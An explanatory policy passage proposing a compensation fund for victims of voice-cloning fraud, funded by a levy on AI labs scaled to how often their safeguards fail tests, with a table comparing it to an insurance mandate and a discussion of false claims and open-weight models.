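A levy based on test results would give labs a reason to take care even if nobody traces fraudulent calls to their models. Suppose two labs have equally popular voice models, which between them cause all the fraud that the fund covers. A regulator finds that one lab's safeguards let through 10 percent of attempts to clone a stranger's voice, and the other's let through 30 percent. If the fund needs $100 million a year, the labs pay $25 million and $75 million. If the second lab then cuts its rate to 10 percent and fraud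 falls in proportion, the fund needs only $50 million and each lab pays $25 million, which saves the second lab $50 million a year.

| | Trout's insurance mandate | Fund with a flat levy | Fund with a levy based on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can collect | People who win damages for a named catastrophe | Anyone who meets the fund's rules | Anyone who meets the fund's rules |
| What a lab gains from care | A lower premium, if the insurer notices | Nothing | A lower levy |
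| Main weakness | Leaves out small and untraceable harms | Doesn't reward prevention | Needs tests that labs can't game |

Any fund would attract false claims, and in many genuine cases nobody would have a recording of the call. Victims who avoid the police or speak little English might apply to a fund no more often than they would sue, so the fund might let banks file claims on their customers' behalf. Somebody would also have to choose which harms the fund covered. If legislators listed only those that had been in the news, it would pay victims of voice cloning but not job applicants who never learned that a model had rejected them.

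Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with. Scammers could switch to one whose developer is abroad or no longer exists, and the remaining labs would pay for fraud that their models had refused to help with. The fund could charge those labs only for the share of fraud that their test results predicted, but then taxpayers would cover the rest or victims would receive less.
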